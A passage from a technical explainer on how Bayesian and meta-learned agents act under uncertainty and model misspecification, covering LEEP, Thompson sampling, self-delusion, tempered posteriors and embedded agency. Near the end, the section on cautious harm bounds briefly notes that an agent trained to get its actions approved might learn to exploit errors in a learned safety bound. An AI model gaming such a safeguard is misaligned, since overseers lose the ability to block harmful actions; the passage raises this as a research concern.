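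Ghosh and colleagues prove this result for memoryless policies. An agent with memory could try A once, learn from the reward which environment it is in, and earn 1 at every later step. The result extends to such agents if they can also read a sign that identifies the environment, which reduces their reward by 0.1. Over two steps, reading the sign first earns 0.9, compared with 0.5 for trying A first. Reading the sign is therefore the best first action, even though it would needlessly lose 0.1 in either environment alone.

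Adding randomness everywhere is no general remedy either. Many algorithms include an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable behaviour in every state. Suppose a maze has ten left-or-right choices in a row, and the exit lies either at the end of ten lefts or at the end of ten rights. After a failed attempt, the agent returns to the start. A memoryless agent should choose at random at the first junction and then keep going in the same direction, which takes two attempts on average. If it also strays 10% of the time at each later junction, it needs about five attempts, and if it chooses at random throughout, it needs 1,024. Useful randomness has to be concentrated where the agent is uncertain. (An agent with memory needs only 1.5 attempts on average.)

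### An ensemble that is random where it is uncertain

Ghosh and colleagues propose a method called LEEP, which approximates the posterior with several policies. They resample a game's training levels with replacement to get four overlapping sets, and train one policy on each. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one. It strongly favors an action when the four policies all do, and is less decisive when they disagree. For example, if the only actions are left and right, and one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.2, their combination goes left 53% of the time.

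A penalty during training keeps each policy close to the combination. A theorem shows that, with a large enough penalty, the joint optimum is the best memoryless policy for the sampled environments. For four policies, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem requires a weight of about 3,500. The experiments used a weight of 1 and a slightly different penalty, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee its results.

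They tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. The agents trained on 200 levels and then played levels from the full distribution. LEEP scored higher than PPO, a standard algorithm, on three games and matched it on the fourth. In the maze game, LEEP averaged 6.5 after 25 million steps and PPO averaged 5.1. When they cut the number of training mazes to 50, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below that of its initial random policy, a decline LEEP avoided. An ensemble without the penalty beat PPO but not LEEP, and taking the highest probabilities from the four policies worked better than averaging them.

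Adding a recurrent memory to a PPO agent did not by itself improve its score on new levels. The memory identified the current training level more than 99% of the time, so training never rewarded the agent for coping with uncertainty.

LEEP's success is evidence that allowing for epistemic uncertainty improves performance. It doesn't show that LEEP comes close to the Bayes-optimal policy, because nobody can compute that policy for these games. LEEP's policies also have no memory, and the label game shows how much that can reduce performance.

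### Three ways to act on a posterior

An agent with a posterior over environments still has to choose an action. It can average the candidate environments into a single model and plan as if that model were true. It can draw one environment at random from the posterior and take the action that would be best there, a method called Thompson sampling after a 1933 paper by William Thompson. Or it can act Bayes-optimally by using Bellman's equation to plan over its own future beliefs.

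The table compares these methods on the label game, the two-pull bandit from the first section, and the two-step game with the sign. All three agents update their posterior after each step and then choose again.

| Method | Average guesses, label game | Expected reward, two-pull bandit | Expected reward, game with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average model | 1.70 | 1.100 | 0 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.90 | 1.074 | 0.50 |
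| Planning over beliefs | 1.70 | 1.108 | 0.90 |

The average-model planner never gives up reward to gain information, because it plans as if its model will never change. It always pulls the known arm and never reads the sign. It does well in the label game only because it updates the model after each failure. If it kept to its initial plan, it would guess "shirt" every time. The average model gives each guess an independent 50% chance of success, so the expected number of guesses under that model is two. In fact, the planner would fail forever half the time.

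Thompson sampling explores without accounting for the value of information. In the bandit, it starts with the unknown arm 45% of the time, because that is the probability that the arm is better than 0.55. It may also try that arm on the last pull, when it can no longer use what it learns. Over two pulls, it gets less reward on average than an agent that never explores. It also never reads the sign, because reading it isn't optimal in either environment.

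Over long horizons, however, Thompson sampling's loss per pull, relative to an agent that knows both arms, shrinks towards zero as it learns, while an agent that always pulls the known arm keeps losing about 0.10 per pull. Ghosh and colleagues point out that a test lasting a single episode favours policies that explore less than Thompson sampling.

A cautious designer might instead plan for the worst candidate environment. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) proves that the Bayes-optimal policy earns more reward in the true environment than this worst-case policy when the data cover the worst-case policy's behaviour poorly enough. It also gives a regret bound for the Bayes-optimal policy that falls as the inverse square root of the amount of data. With 1,000 candidate environments, a million samples, rewards between 0 and 1, a discount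 factor of 0.9 and the coverage term set to 1, the bound at 95% confidence is about 2.5, compared with a maximum possible total discounted reward of 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound exceeds the maximum possible total.

### Training each kind of agent

Meta-learning can produce a Thompson sampler or a Bayes-optimal planner, depending on the training signal. Ortega and colleagues gave a template for each in 2019. As in training for forecasts, each round starts from a hidden task θ, but the network's memory now receives the network's actions as well as their results.

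The template for Thompson sampling needs an expert who knows θ. At each step the network outputs a probability for every action, samples one and carries it out. The expert then reveals what they would have done in the same position, and the loss is the cross-entropy between the expert's probabilities and the network's. Since the network doesn't know θ, its best output is an average over experts:

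$$\pi(a \mid \text{history}) = \sum_{\theta} P(\theta \mid \text{history})\,P(a \mid \theta, \text{history})$$

Sampling from this average is the same as drawing θ from the posterior and then acting as the expert for that θ would. In the label game, the expert always names the right label, so the network learns to guess "shirt", "coat" and "dress" with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If "shirt" is wrong, it guesses "coat" with probability 0.6 and "dress" with probability 0.4. These probabilities are the best possible forecast of the expert, but sampling from them takes 1.9 guesses on average, compared with 1.7 when guessing the most likely remaining label each time.

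A sampler that draws a new hypothesis at every step can also behave erratically, because it keeps switching from one expert's strategy to another's. One remedy is to keep the same hypothesis for a whole episode, but if the test lasts only one episode, the agent never uses what it learns. In the label game, it would draw the wrong label 62% of the time and therefore fail forever.

The template for the Bayes-optimal agent replaces the expert with a reward. The network outputs an estimated value q for each action, meaning the reward it expects from that action and everything after it. Training reduces the squared difference between two successive estimates,

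$$\left[\,r_t + q_{t+1}(a_{t+1}) - q_t(a_t)\,\right]^2$$

while holding the first two terms fixed as a target. In the game with the sign, the value of reading it rises as the network learns to use the answer.

Training on reward is harder than imitation because the value of an early action depends on how well the network will act later, which it is still learning, and because the data come from its own partly trained policy. The template therefore uses annealing, in which the network starts by choosing actions almost uniformly and gradually concentrates on those with the highest estimated values. Designers usually find the schedule by trial and error. Training on reward can work well on small problems, as it did for the two-armed bandits of Mikulik and colleagues.

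An agent that learns only from informed experts will not learn to read the sign, because an expert who knows the environment never reads it. With a reward signal, the agent can discover actions like this itself.

Recent theory gives several kinds of guarantee for in-context reinforcement learning, in which a trained network improves its policy using the interactions in its input. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) proves a lower bound on how much the learned policy improves on the one that collected its data, though the improved policy can still be far from optimal. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the network an estimate of the value that its context supports, and derives a tighter bound on the network's shortfall from the best policy. Its analysis shows that the estimate raises the probability of the best policy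 if the estimate's error is less than half the difference in value between that policy and the next-best one. These theoretical bounds don't establish how close any particular trained network comes to the Bayes-optimal policy.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

An easier way to build an agent is to train a network to predict records of expert behaviour, then let it act by sampling from its own predictions. This can fail even if the predictions are perfect. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this problem self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*.

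Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. In records of many such choices, the expert therefore opens each box half the time and finds a prize every time. A network trained on these records will correctly predict that the expert is equally likely to open either box and will find a prize in the one they open.

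Now the network itself opens a box without knowing where the prize is. Say it samples box 1. If it treats this action like any other data, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{opens 1}) = \frac{\tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0} = 1$$

The network now predicts a prize with certainty, and it would have done the same after opening box 2. The calculation is right for the expert, whose choice depended on the prize's location, but the network's choice did not depend on it and so is no evidence of where the prize is.

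The correct calculation treats the action as an *intervention*, written do(a), which cuts the link from the hidden location to the choice. The belief about the location stays at one half, and so does the forecast:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{do(opens 1)}) = \tfrac12 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = \tfrac12$$

In general, if θ is what the expert knew, a is the action and o is the result, the two updates are

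$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

The second omits the term P(a | θ), so the agent learns from the results of its actions but not from having chosen them.

The extra term can outweigh the evidence from the results. Ortega and colleagues consider a bandit with five arms, where the best arm gives a reward 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each other arm with probability 0.1. Suppose the agent pulls arm 3 and gets no reward. The correct update divides the odds that arm 3 is best, relative to any other arm, by three, so its probability of being best falls from 20% to about 8%. A deluded agent also multiplies those odds by six, because an expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best. The probability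 then rises to 33%, so the agent becomes more confident in arm 3 after a failure because it treats its own choice as evidence.

They show three runs of 20 pulls for each kind of update. With the deluded update, two of the three runs settled on a wrong arm, while all three runs with the correct update ended mostly on the best arm. These few runs are only an illustration, and they don't quite fit the description of the agents. One run contains 18 consecutive pulls of the same arm, which would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance if the agent copied an expert who pulls the favoured arm 60% of the time. The agents probably followed a more deterministic rule, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic of the update.

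Language models can make the same error in text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to guess a paper's author and writes "Maxwell". People who named an author in the model's training text mostly had a reason to, so the model may then treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and repeat the claim with growing confidence.

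### How training can prevent it

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy they call counterfactual teaching, which is essentially the 2019 template for Thompson sampling. The network acts on its own predictions, the expert then reveals what they would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the network gave to that action. Training then discards the expert's action, and the history continues from the network's own. The network learns to predict the results of actions from ordinary log loss. In the box game, it would see frogs after half of its choices and learn to forecast a prize with probability one half.

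This requires an expert who can respond to whatever the network does. With recorded demonstrations alone, training fails the first time the network chooses differently from the expert. If the expert opened box 1 and the network opens box 2, the record doesn't show what the network would have found. Another record that begins with box 2 can't fill the gap, since the prize may have been elsewhere in that game. More records don't help, because they would look the same whether the expert knew where the prize was or the prize appears in whichever box someone opens. In the second case, it would be correct to predict a prize in whichever box the network opens. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered training from demonstrations alone an open problem that would require assumptions about what the expert knew.

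Douglas and colleagues avoid the need for an expert by retraining the predictor on its own actions and their results. In the box game, the predictor's own records contain a prize half the time, so a predictor trained only on them correctly forecasts a prize with probability 0.5. If half of its training data still came from the expert, it would forecast 0.75.

Retraining also corrects a related error, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first choice wins half the time whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. A network learns from players who choose at random and is then asked to act like a winner. Only a third of the winning random players started with a diamond, because most players who started that way later chose a heart and lost. The network therefore starts with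 a diamond only a third of the time, as if a random player would make the other two choices, even though the network itself would always choose two more diamonds and win.

If the network trains on its own games and again imitates the winners, it starts with a diamond half the time. Further rounds raise this to two thirds and then to 80%. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to an optimal policy in finite problems with a win-or-lose reward at the end, and report that experiments on simple games agree with their analysis. This method requires the network to interact with the environment, so recorded data alone aren't enough.

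### When the problem does not arise

Conditioning and intervention give the same forecast when the agent sees everything that influenced the expert's choice. For example, if someone tells the network which box holds the prize, its own action adds no information about the location. The error is also small when observations soon reveal the task, because their evidence outweighs the false evidence from the agent's actions. Standard reinforcement learning also avoids the problem, because its models take actions as inputs and don't assign them probabilities that depend on hidden facts.

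Seeing everything the expert saw protects an agent only if it can interpret what it sees. Suppose a network learns from records of a keeper who reads zoo maps perfectly and uses them to find the otters. Given a map it can't read, the network picks an enclosure more or less at random, because its epistemic uncertainty hides the otters' location as effectively as if the map left it out. But in every record, the keeper found otters in the enclosure he chose, so the network may forecast success for whichever enclosure it picks.

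## When the truth lies outside the system's hypotheses

An agent's model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses is the true environment. More evidence can then make the agent's decisions worse, even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly. By contrast, more evidence would help the robot that can't read its map if the right reading is among its hypotheses.

### Berk's theorem

Robert Berk showed in 1966 that if the observations are independent draws from a distribution p\* that is not among the hypotheses, then under some technical conditions the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from p\*. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) state this result for a countable list of hypotheses in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*

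Each observation x changes the log-odds between two hypotheses q₁ and q₂ by log [q₁(x)/q₂(x)]. The average change is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}\left[\log\frac{q_1(x)}{q_2(x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q_2) - \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q_1)$$

so the log-odds grow in proportion to the number of observations, in favour of the nearer hypothesis. If the truth is on the list, its own divergence is zero and it wins.

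Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but an agent allows only 45% or 95% and considers them equally likely at first. Its forecast for the first toss is 70% heads, so it bets on heads, which is correct. Each tail then multiplies the odds for 45% by 0.55/0.05 = 11, and each head divides them by 0.95/0.45, or about 2.1. After 60 heads and 40 tails, the log-odds for 45% are

$$40\ln 11 - 60\ln\frac{0.95}{0.45} \approx 51$$

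which means odds of about 10²² to one. The agent is now practically certain that the coin favours tails. It bets on tails and expects to win 55% of the time, but it wins only 40%. If it had ignored every toss, it would still be betting on heads and winning 60%.

The 45% hypothesis diverges from the true coin by 0.045 nats per toss and the 95% hypothesis by 0.556, a difference of 0.51. The same thing happens with any coin that lands heads between 50% and 76% of the time. A network trained to the minimum of its loss on these two kinds of coin would make the same bets, just as the memorizing predictor in linear regression settled on the training weight nearest to the true one.

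### Why the posterior looks normal

The agent cannot tell from its posterior that the truth lies outside its hypotheses. Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the data, so the posterior only compares the hypotheses with each other. If the data were a million times less likely under every hypothesis, that factor would cancel and the posterior would stay the same.

The mutual-information measure of epistemic uncertainty does not reveal the problem either, because it is practically zero once the agent is sure of 45%. The agent calculates that its remaining uncertainty is all aleatoric and that it has nothing left to investigate.

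The probability of the data would provide the missing warning, but the division discards it. If the coin landed heads 45% of the time, 100 tosses would produce 60 or more heads only about 0.2% of the time. An agent could run this test alongside its updates, but it would also need a way to act when the test fails, which its hypotheses don't supply.

### When the nearest hypothesis is the wrong one to use

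KL divergence heavily penalises a hypothesis that assigns low probability to common events. The 95% hypothesis gives a 5% probability to tails, which come up 40% of the time. But the best choice in an even-money bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 50%, and the 95% hypothesis is on the correct side.

An agent could instead score its hypotheses by how many bets they lose. Over the 100 tosses, the 95% hypothesis bets on heads and loses 40 times, while the 45% hypothesis bets on tails and loses 60 times. Statisticians call an update that uses a loss in place of the likelihood generalised Bayes. It works for the bet it was designed for, but a different hypothesis may be better for other bets. If a ticket costs 0.80 and pays 1 on heads, an agent that believes the 95% hypothesis will buy it and lose 0.20 on average, while an agent that believes the 45% hypothesis will rightly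 decline.

The nearest hypothesis can do more harm the farther it is from the truth. By Pinsker's inequality, in a one-off decision with rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that relies on a hypothesis K nats from the truth loses at most √(2K) on average. For the coin, this bound is 0.30 and the actual loss is 0.20. A hypothesis within 0.0002 nats of the truth would limit the average loss to 0.02. Misspecification is therefore often harmless when an agent has many closely spaced hypotheses around the truth, but dangerous when all its hypotheses are far away.

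Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017) that Bayesian updating can go wrong even when the nearest hypothesis is also the best one to use. Their candidates were linear regressions of varying complexity, all of which assumed the same amount of noise at every point. About half of the simulated points were noiseless and lay at the origin, while the others were noisy. The true regression line was among the candidates, but as the sample grew, the posterior moved to ever more complex candidates that predicted badly.

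This happens because a Bayesian forecast averages over hypotheses, and the average can be nearer to the truth than any one of them. In the coin example, a mixture with 70% of its weight on the 45% hypothesis and 30% on the other would forecast exactly 60%. In the regressions, the complicated candidates agree at the origin and disagree elsewhere, so their averaged forecast is narrow where the data have no noise and wide where they do. It therefore approximates the changing noise, which no single candidate can represent. The Bayesian update gives these candidates more weight because they predict well together, although each predicts poorly by itself. Berk's theorem doesn't rule this out at realistic sample sizes, because it describes a limit and gives no bound on how much data an agent needs to approach it.

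### Two ways for a trained network to fail

The agent with the coin computed the right posterior for the wrong model. A trained network can also fail to compute any coherent posterior. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a software library for amortized inference, compares such networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo. If that method converges, it returns the correct posterior for the assumed model, however bad the model is. A network learns from simulated data, so when real data look very different, its output may reflect accidents of its training and not match the model's posterior.

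One of the two failures can occur without the other, as a simple problem shows. An agent estimates an unknown mean from 100 observations, each with variance 1, and its prior for the mean is a standard normal distribution. Suppose the true mean is 5 and the observations average 5. The exact posterior is centred on 4.95, so the bad prior does almost no harm. But if a network learned from simulations under this prior, only about one in 3.5 million of its training datasets would have a true mean of 5 or more, so training would hardly constrain its output for such data.

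Now suppose the prior is right but the observations have a variance of 20. The exact calculation is itself badly overconfident, because its posterior still has a standard deviation of 0.1 while the average of the observations is typically off by 0.45.

Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025), in *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, tested networks on a two-dimensional version of this problem and varied the prior and the likelihood separately. When the prior was wrong, every network did poorly compared with the exact posterior. When the observations were noisier than assumed, the networks were less sensitive to the error than the exact posterior was. Departing from Bayes' rule happened to help in the second case, but this benefit is not reliable.

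The tests were mainly meant to evaluate domain adaptation. A network for amortized inference usually condenses each dataset into summary statistics. Domain adaptation adds a training penalty that makes the summaries of real data resemble those of simulated data, so that the rest of the network receives inputs like those it was trained on. One version penalises a statistical distance between the two sets of summaries. An adversarial version penalises summaries that let a classifier distinguish real data from simulated data. A third method in the comparison adds artificial noise to the simulations instead of using a penalty.

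In a larger test, the networks had to restore blurred images of handwritten digits. Elsemüller and colleagues changed the prior by taking digits from a different collection, whose images had narrower margins. They changed the likelihood by adding extra blur or random black and white pixels, or by blacking out two rows. The table gives the error of the restored images, where lower is better.

| Method | Different digits (prior) | Extra blur | Random pixels | Black rows |
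|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.252 | 0.169 | 0.326 | 0.326 |
| Added noise | 0.312 | 0.186 | 0.176 | 0.202 |
| Distance penalty | 0.312 | 0.134 | 0.253 | 0.175 |
| Adversarial penalty | 0.342 | 0.109 | 0.207 | 0.173 |

Domain adaptation helped with all three changes to the likelihood but did worse than plain training when the prior changed. The table shows the best of three penalty strengths in each case, which slightly favors the adapted networks. The pattern makes sense because the network should ignore extra blur or blacked-out rows, but it is supposed to report a change in the digits themselves, and matching the summaries hides that change. Too strong a penalty can make the summaries uninformative. This happened at the highest setting of the distance penalty, where the error was about 0.32 in all three likelihood tests.

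Another approach is to train on the unfamiliar data directly. The usual training objective requires the true parameters of each dataset, which only a simulator can supply. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, compare this objective with reverse KL, which scores the network's proposed parameters by how well they fit the data and the prior. Reverse KL doesn't need the true parameters, so the data can come from any source. In one test, they assumed a nonlinear regression model, although the data came from a different kind of process. Training on data from that process instead of simulated data lowered the squared prediction error from 0.155 to 0.066.

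The usual objective had an error of 14.7 in the same test, but that gap is weak evidence about misspecification because the usual objective also did far worse than reverse KL on one-dimensional nonlinear regression when the assumed model was correct, with an error of about 50 compared with about 0.4. Training on real data brings that data into the training distribution, but the network still learns a posterior for the wrong model.

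### Detecting the mismatch

Checking a network on fresh simulations cannot reveal either failure. In one case in the two-dimensional test, the adversarial network did well on simulated data but failed drastically on the observed data.

Kühmichel and colleagues describe detection as integral to current practice in amortized inference. Their software compares the summary statistics of a real dataset with those of the simulations and flags the dataset if it looks atypical. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average relative to the spread in each direction. It suits summaries that are roughly normally distributed, and an extra training loss can make them more so.

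The coin example shows why the shape of the distribution matters. In simulations from the two hypotheses, the number of heads in 100 tosses averages 70, with a standard deviation of about 25. An observed count of 60 is only 0.4 standard deviations from the average, so it looks ordinary by that measure, but only about one simulation in a thousand gives between 60 and 80 heads.

Elsemüller and colleagues recommend simulating new data from the network's posterior and comparing them with the observations as a second check. In the two-dimensional test, this check reliably detected the failures of domain adaptation under a wrong prior but was barely sensitive to errors in the likelihood. It was more informative for the images.

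If a dataset looks suspicious and someone can calculate the likelihood, importance sampling can reweight the network's proposed parameters using their exact posterior probabilities. This can recover the posterior for the assumed model as long as the proposals cover the right region. It can't correct a wrong model, so an agent with a wrong model needs one of the following remedies.

### Tempered posteriors

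The simplest remedy is to deliberately use a fractional, or tempered, posterior, which some transformers approximate by accident on long inputs. The agent raises the likelihood to a power η below one. In the regression problem, this preserves more of the prior's preference for simple candidates. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η with a method called SafeBayes, which draws single hypotheses from the posterior and measures how well they predict the next observation on average. Testing each hypothesis separately prevents the mixture from making the posterior look better than it is. The method gave encouraging results on their data.

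Choosing η this way requires computing the posterior many times, for different values of η and different amounts of data. If the model is correct, an η below 1 also makes the agent learn more slowly. With η = 0.1, it needs ten times as many observations to reach the same log-odds as it would with η = 1.

Tempering doesn't change which hypothesis the evidence favours, so it can't help the agent with the coin. With η = 0.1, the log-odds after 100 tosses are 5.1 instead of 51, and the agent still gives the 45% hypothesis a probability of over 99%. Tempering only delays the agent's switch to betting on tails, from four or five tosses to about 43.

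### A learned error model

An agent can also describe how its model might be wrong and fit that description to the data. In *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models*, O'Callaghan, Mandel and Gilmore (2025) assume that a real observation equals a simulated one plus normally distributed error. They train one network to imitate the simulator. They then fit the size and direction of the error, together with the network that estimates the posterior, to many real observations whose true parameters are unknown. The error can be the same for all parameter values or vary with them.

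They tested both versions on four problems with 100,000 simulations and 10,000 real observations. In an epidemic model, the simulator left out a reporting delay, in which health authorities recorded 5% of weekend infections on the following Monday. The plain network's credible regions contained the true infection and recovery rates much less often than they should have. With the parameter-dependent error model, the regions were slightly too cautious and the estimates were more accurate.

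O'Callaghan and colleagues say their method was the only one in the comparison that was both nearly calibrated and accurate on all four problems. That is a little generous for the pendulum problem, where both versions of the method were noticeably underconfident and had larger parameter errors than the plain network. The method did well on the one problem with a wrong prior, but a single success is limited evidence.

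The extra stages add computation to training but don't slow the finished network. The method also needs a reasonable number of real observations. In one experiment it was stable with more than 100, but very small sets led to poor coverage.

More seriously, the data can't show whether the chosen kind of error is the right one. Suppose the agent with the coin decides that someone may be misreporting the tosses. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time, with 39% of the results reported wrongly, would produce the observed 60% reported heads. The agent's forecasts of the reports therefore become correct, and it bets on heads again. But if the reports were accurate all along, it is now badly wrong about the coin. O'Callaghan and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the choice of error family, which they call its central assumption.

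### Concern that grows with unexplained evidence

Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, keeps the hypotheses and changes how the agent chooses. The agent imagines an opponent who may replace each hypothesis q with a worse distribution p, but pays a price for moving far from q. The value of an action under q is

$$\min_{p}\left\{\mathbb{E}_p[u] + \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right\}$$

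where u is the reward and λ is the agent's concern. A higher λ makes changes cheaper for the opponent and the agent more cautious. The agent averages these values over its ordinary posterior.

Lanzani then ties the concern to the evidence. After t observations, let L be the log-likelihood of the data under the best of a wider class of distributions, minus their log-likelihood under the agent's best hypothesis. The concern is

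$$\lambda = \frac{L}{ct}$$

for some constant c. If the hypotheses explain the data well, λ falls towards zero and the agent acts like an ordinary Bayesian.

Suppose the agent with the coin may also decline to bet and receive 0.5 for certain. With no concern for misspecification, it bets on tails and earns 0.4 on average, less than the 0.5 it could have guaranteed without knowing anything about the coin. Under the new rule, L/t is about 0.045. The opponent can push the value of betting on tails below 0.5 if λ exceeds 0.40, which happens when c is below about 0.11. The agent then takes the certain payment and avoids the loss, but it never discovers that betting on heads would earn 0.6 on average.

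Lanzani proves that for every decision problem and tolerance, there is a value of c that gives the agent two guarantees. Even under misspecification, its long-run average reward is at most slightly below what it could guarantee against every outcome. If its hypotheses are nearly right, it loses almost nothing beyond what an ordinary Bayesian might lose by exploring too little. In some problems, no rule can provide both guarantees if its concern becomes vanishingly small or overwhelmingly large compared with L/t. If the agent is too lenient and its behaviour settles, it settles on an action that is best under the hypotheses nearest to the truth, as the ordinary Bayesian does. If it is too demanding, it ends up preparing for the worst case.

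An agent's actions can also determine which hypothesis looks best. In one of Lanzani's examples, a worker can earn 1 with low effort or 2 with high effort, which has a personal cost of 0.4. The average tax rate is 25% on the lower income and 50% on the higher one, but the worker believes in a single flat rate. Low effort is better, with a net value of 0.75 compared with 0.60. But a worker who has been choosing high effort has seen a rate of 50%, so they expect low effort to yield 0.50 and keep choosing high effort.

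Unexplained evidence can break this pattern, because random variation in the tax bill doesn't match what the worker expects and high income magnifies the risk. With the variances in the example, λ settles near 0.1/c, so high effort stops being stable if c is below about 2.9. Lanzani's numerical illustration sets c to 10, which by the paper's definition is too large to change the worker's choice.

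Low effort becomes stable only if c is below about 0.8. Between these values the worker keeps switching, since a period of low effort makes the tax rate look low and high effort look attractive. Lanzani uses similar cycles to explain monetary policy. The central bank's models explain the results of a cautious policy well, so the bank becomes less concerned and tries a bolder one. When the models fail, it returns to caution.

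Concern for misspecification can worsen some mistakes. Lanzani gives the example of correlation neglect, in which a buyer overlooks the connection between a seller's asking price and the value of the goods. The right c also differs between problems, and an agent that doesn't know how its hypotheses are wrong has no obvious way to choose c. The agents in these theorems consider only the immediate reward, so the results don't cover exploring for the sake of later rewards.

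### Worst-case choice over sets of models

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The agent values a policy by the lowest expected reward that any distribution in the set gives it. It can also put a prior over several such sets and average their worst-case values.

A hypothesis of this kind can describe one feature of the world and leave the rest open. For example, the hypothesis might be that each toss has at least a 55% chance of landing heads, and that this chance may vary in any way from toss to toss. The 60% coin fits this hypothesis, as do too many others for any agent to list. Betting on heads guarantees an average of 0.55, so the agent prefers it to a certain 0.5 without needing to know the exact probability.

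This generality requires more computation, because the agent has to find the worst case in each set. Learning is also harder. If the agent updated every distribution in a set by Bayes' rule and then looked for the new worst case, it could abandon a plan that it had good reason to adopt. To stay consistent, it has to keep track of the rewards it would have received in histories that didn't happen.

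Worst-case choice can also be needlessly cautious. If an agent puts the 45% and 95% coins in a single set, it values a bet on heads at only 0.45, so it takes the certain 0.5. If the coin lands heads 95% of the time, the agent gives up an average of 0.45 per toss, even though its set contained the truth. Lanzani likewise shows that an agent that always prepares for the worst of its models can lose reward even when one of them is correct. An infra-Bayesian agent can avoid this by treating the two coins as separate hypotheses and learning which one fits. Its results then depend on how someone divided the possibilities into sets, much as a Bayesian's depend on the prior. The truth must still belong to one of the sets, but this is a much weaker requirement than having the exact truth on a list.

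### Cautious bounds on harm

Bengio and colleagues have the narrower goal of blocking actions that are too likely to cause harm. An ordinary Bayesian would average the probability of harm over its hypotheses, so the correct hypotheses might have little influence if they are a minority that predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues propose relying instead on the most pessimistic hypothesis that is still plausible.

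One method, which allows data to depend on earlier data and actions, ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability. It keeps each hypothesis whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis stays in this set forever. The highest probability of harm given by any hypothesis in the set is then an upper bound on the real probability of harm.

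One test of the safeguard used a ten-armed bandit that explodes, ending the episode, if a reward exceeds a certain threshold. The rewards depend on a hidden vector of ten binary digits, which gives 1,024 equally likely hypotheses. The guarantee holds with 95% confidence only if α is below about 0.00005. With very small values of α, the safeguard rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were common. Intermediate values did about as well as the ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer.

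Large values of α were also unreliable for dangerous actions, where reliability mattered most. The intended upper bound exceeded the true risk more often than the theory guarantees, but mainly for the safer actions. For actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, the bound was usually below the true risk.

These bounds assume that the truth has a positive prior probability. Suppose a device explodes whenever the 60% coin lands heads, and the safeguard blocks any action with a risk above 50%. After the 100 tosses, the 95% hypothesis has a posterior probability of about 10⁻²² and drops out of the plausible set for any practical α. Under the most pessimistic remaining hypothesis, the risk is 45%, so the safeguard allows an action that causes harm 60% of the time.

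Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem. A complete theory of the world would be too large to work with, so they suggest looking for bounds that require only partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong. They also note that a learned estimate of the bound will have errors, which an agent trained to get its actions approved might learn to exploit.

### An agent inside its own world

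In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue that misspecification is normal for any agent that is part of the world it models. If the agent's memory has n bits and the rest of the world has m, the world can be in 2ⁿ⁺ᵐ states but the memory in only 2ⁿ, so the agent can't have a separate memory state for each state of the world. A complete model would also have to include the agent and the model itself.

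The counting argument still allows a compressed description of the world. A few physical laws may govern an enormous world, and a computer program can contain a copy of its own code. An agent could therefore have the true laws among its hypotheses. But it generally can't calculate all their consequences in time to use them, because the calculation is itself one of the events it would have to predict.

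Self-prediction sets a stricter limit. If an agent predicts whether it will choose left or right and then does the opposite, no definite prediction can be correct, however much computing power the agent has. The same difficulty arises when two agents try to outguess each other, since each would need a hypothesis about an opponent at least as complex as itself.

Randomisation can avoid this particular problem. In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein constructed a class of environments that contains agents that are Bayes-optimal with respect to that same class. Their construction relies on a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. The oracle randomises when a definite answer would contradict itself. So hypotheses that include the agent are logically possible, but the construction needs much more computation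 than any real agent has.

The more an agent affects what it predicts, the more it matters that the agent leaves itself out of its hypotheses. A weather forecaster can ignore its own existence with almost no loss of accuracy, but a trader whose orders move the market can't, because the prices in its data partly reflect its own earlier decisions.

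## How closely language models update beliefs by Bayes' rule

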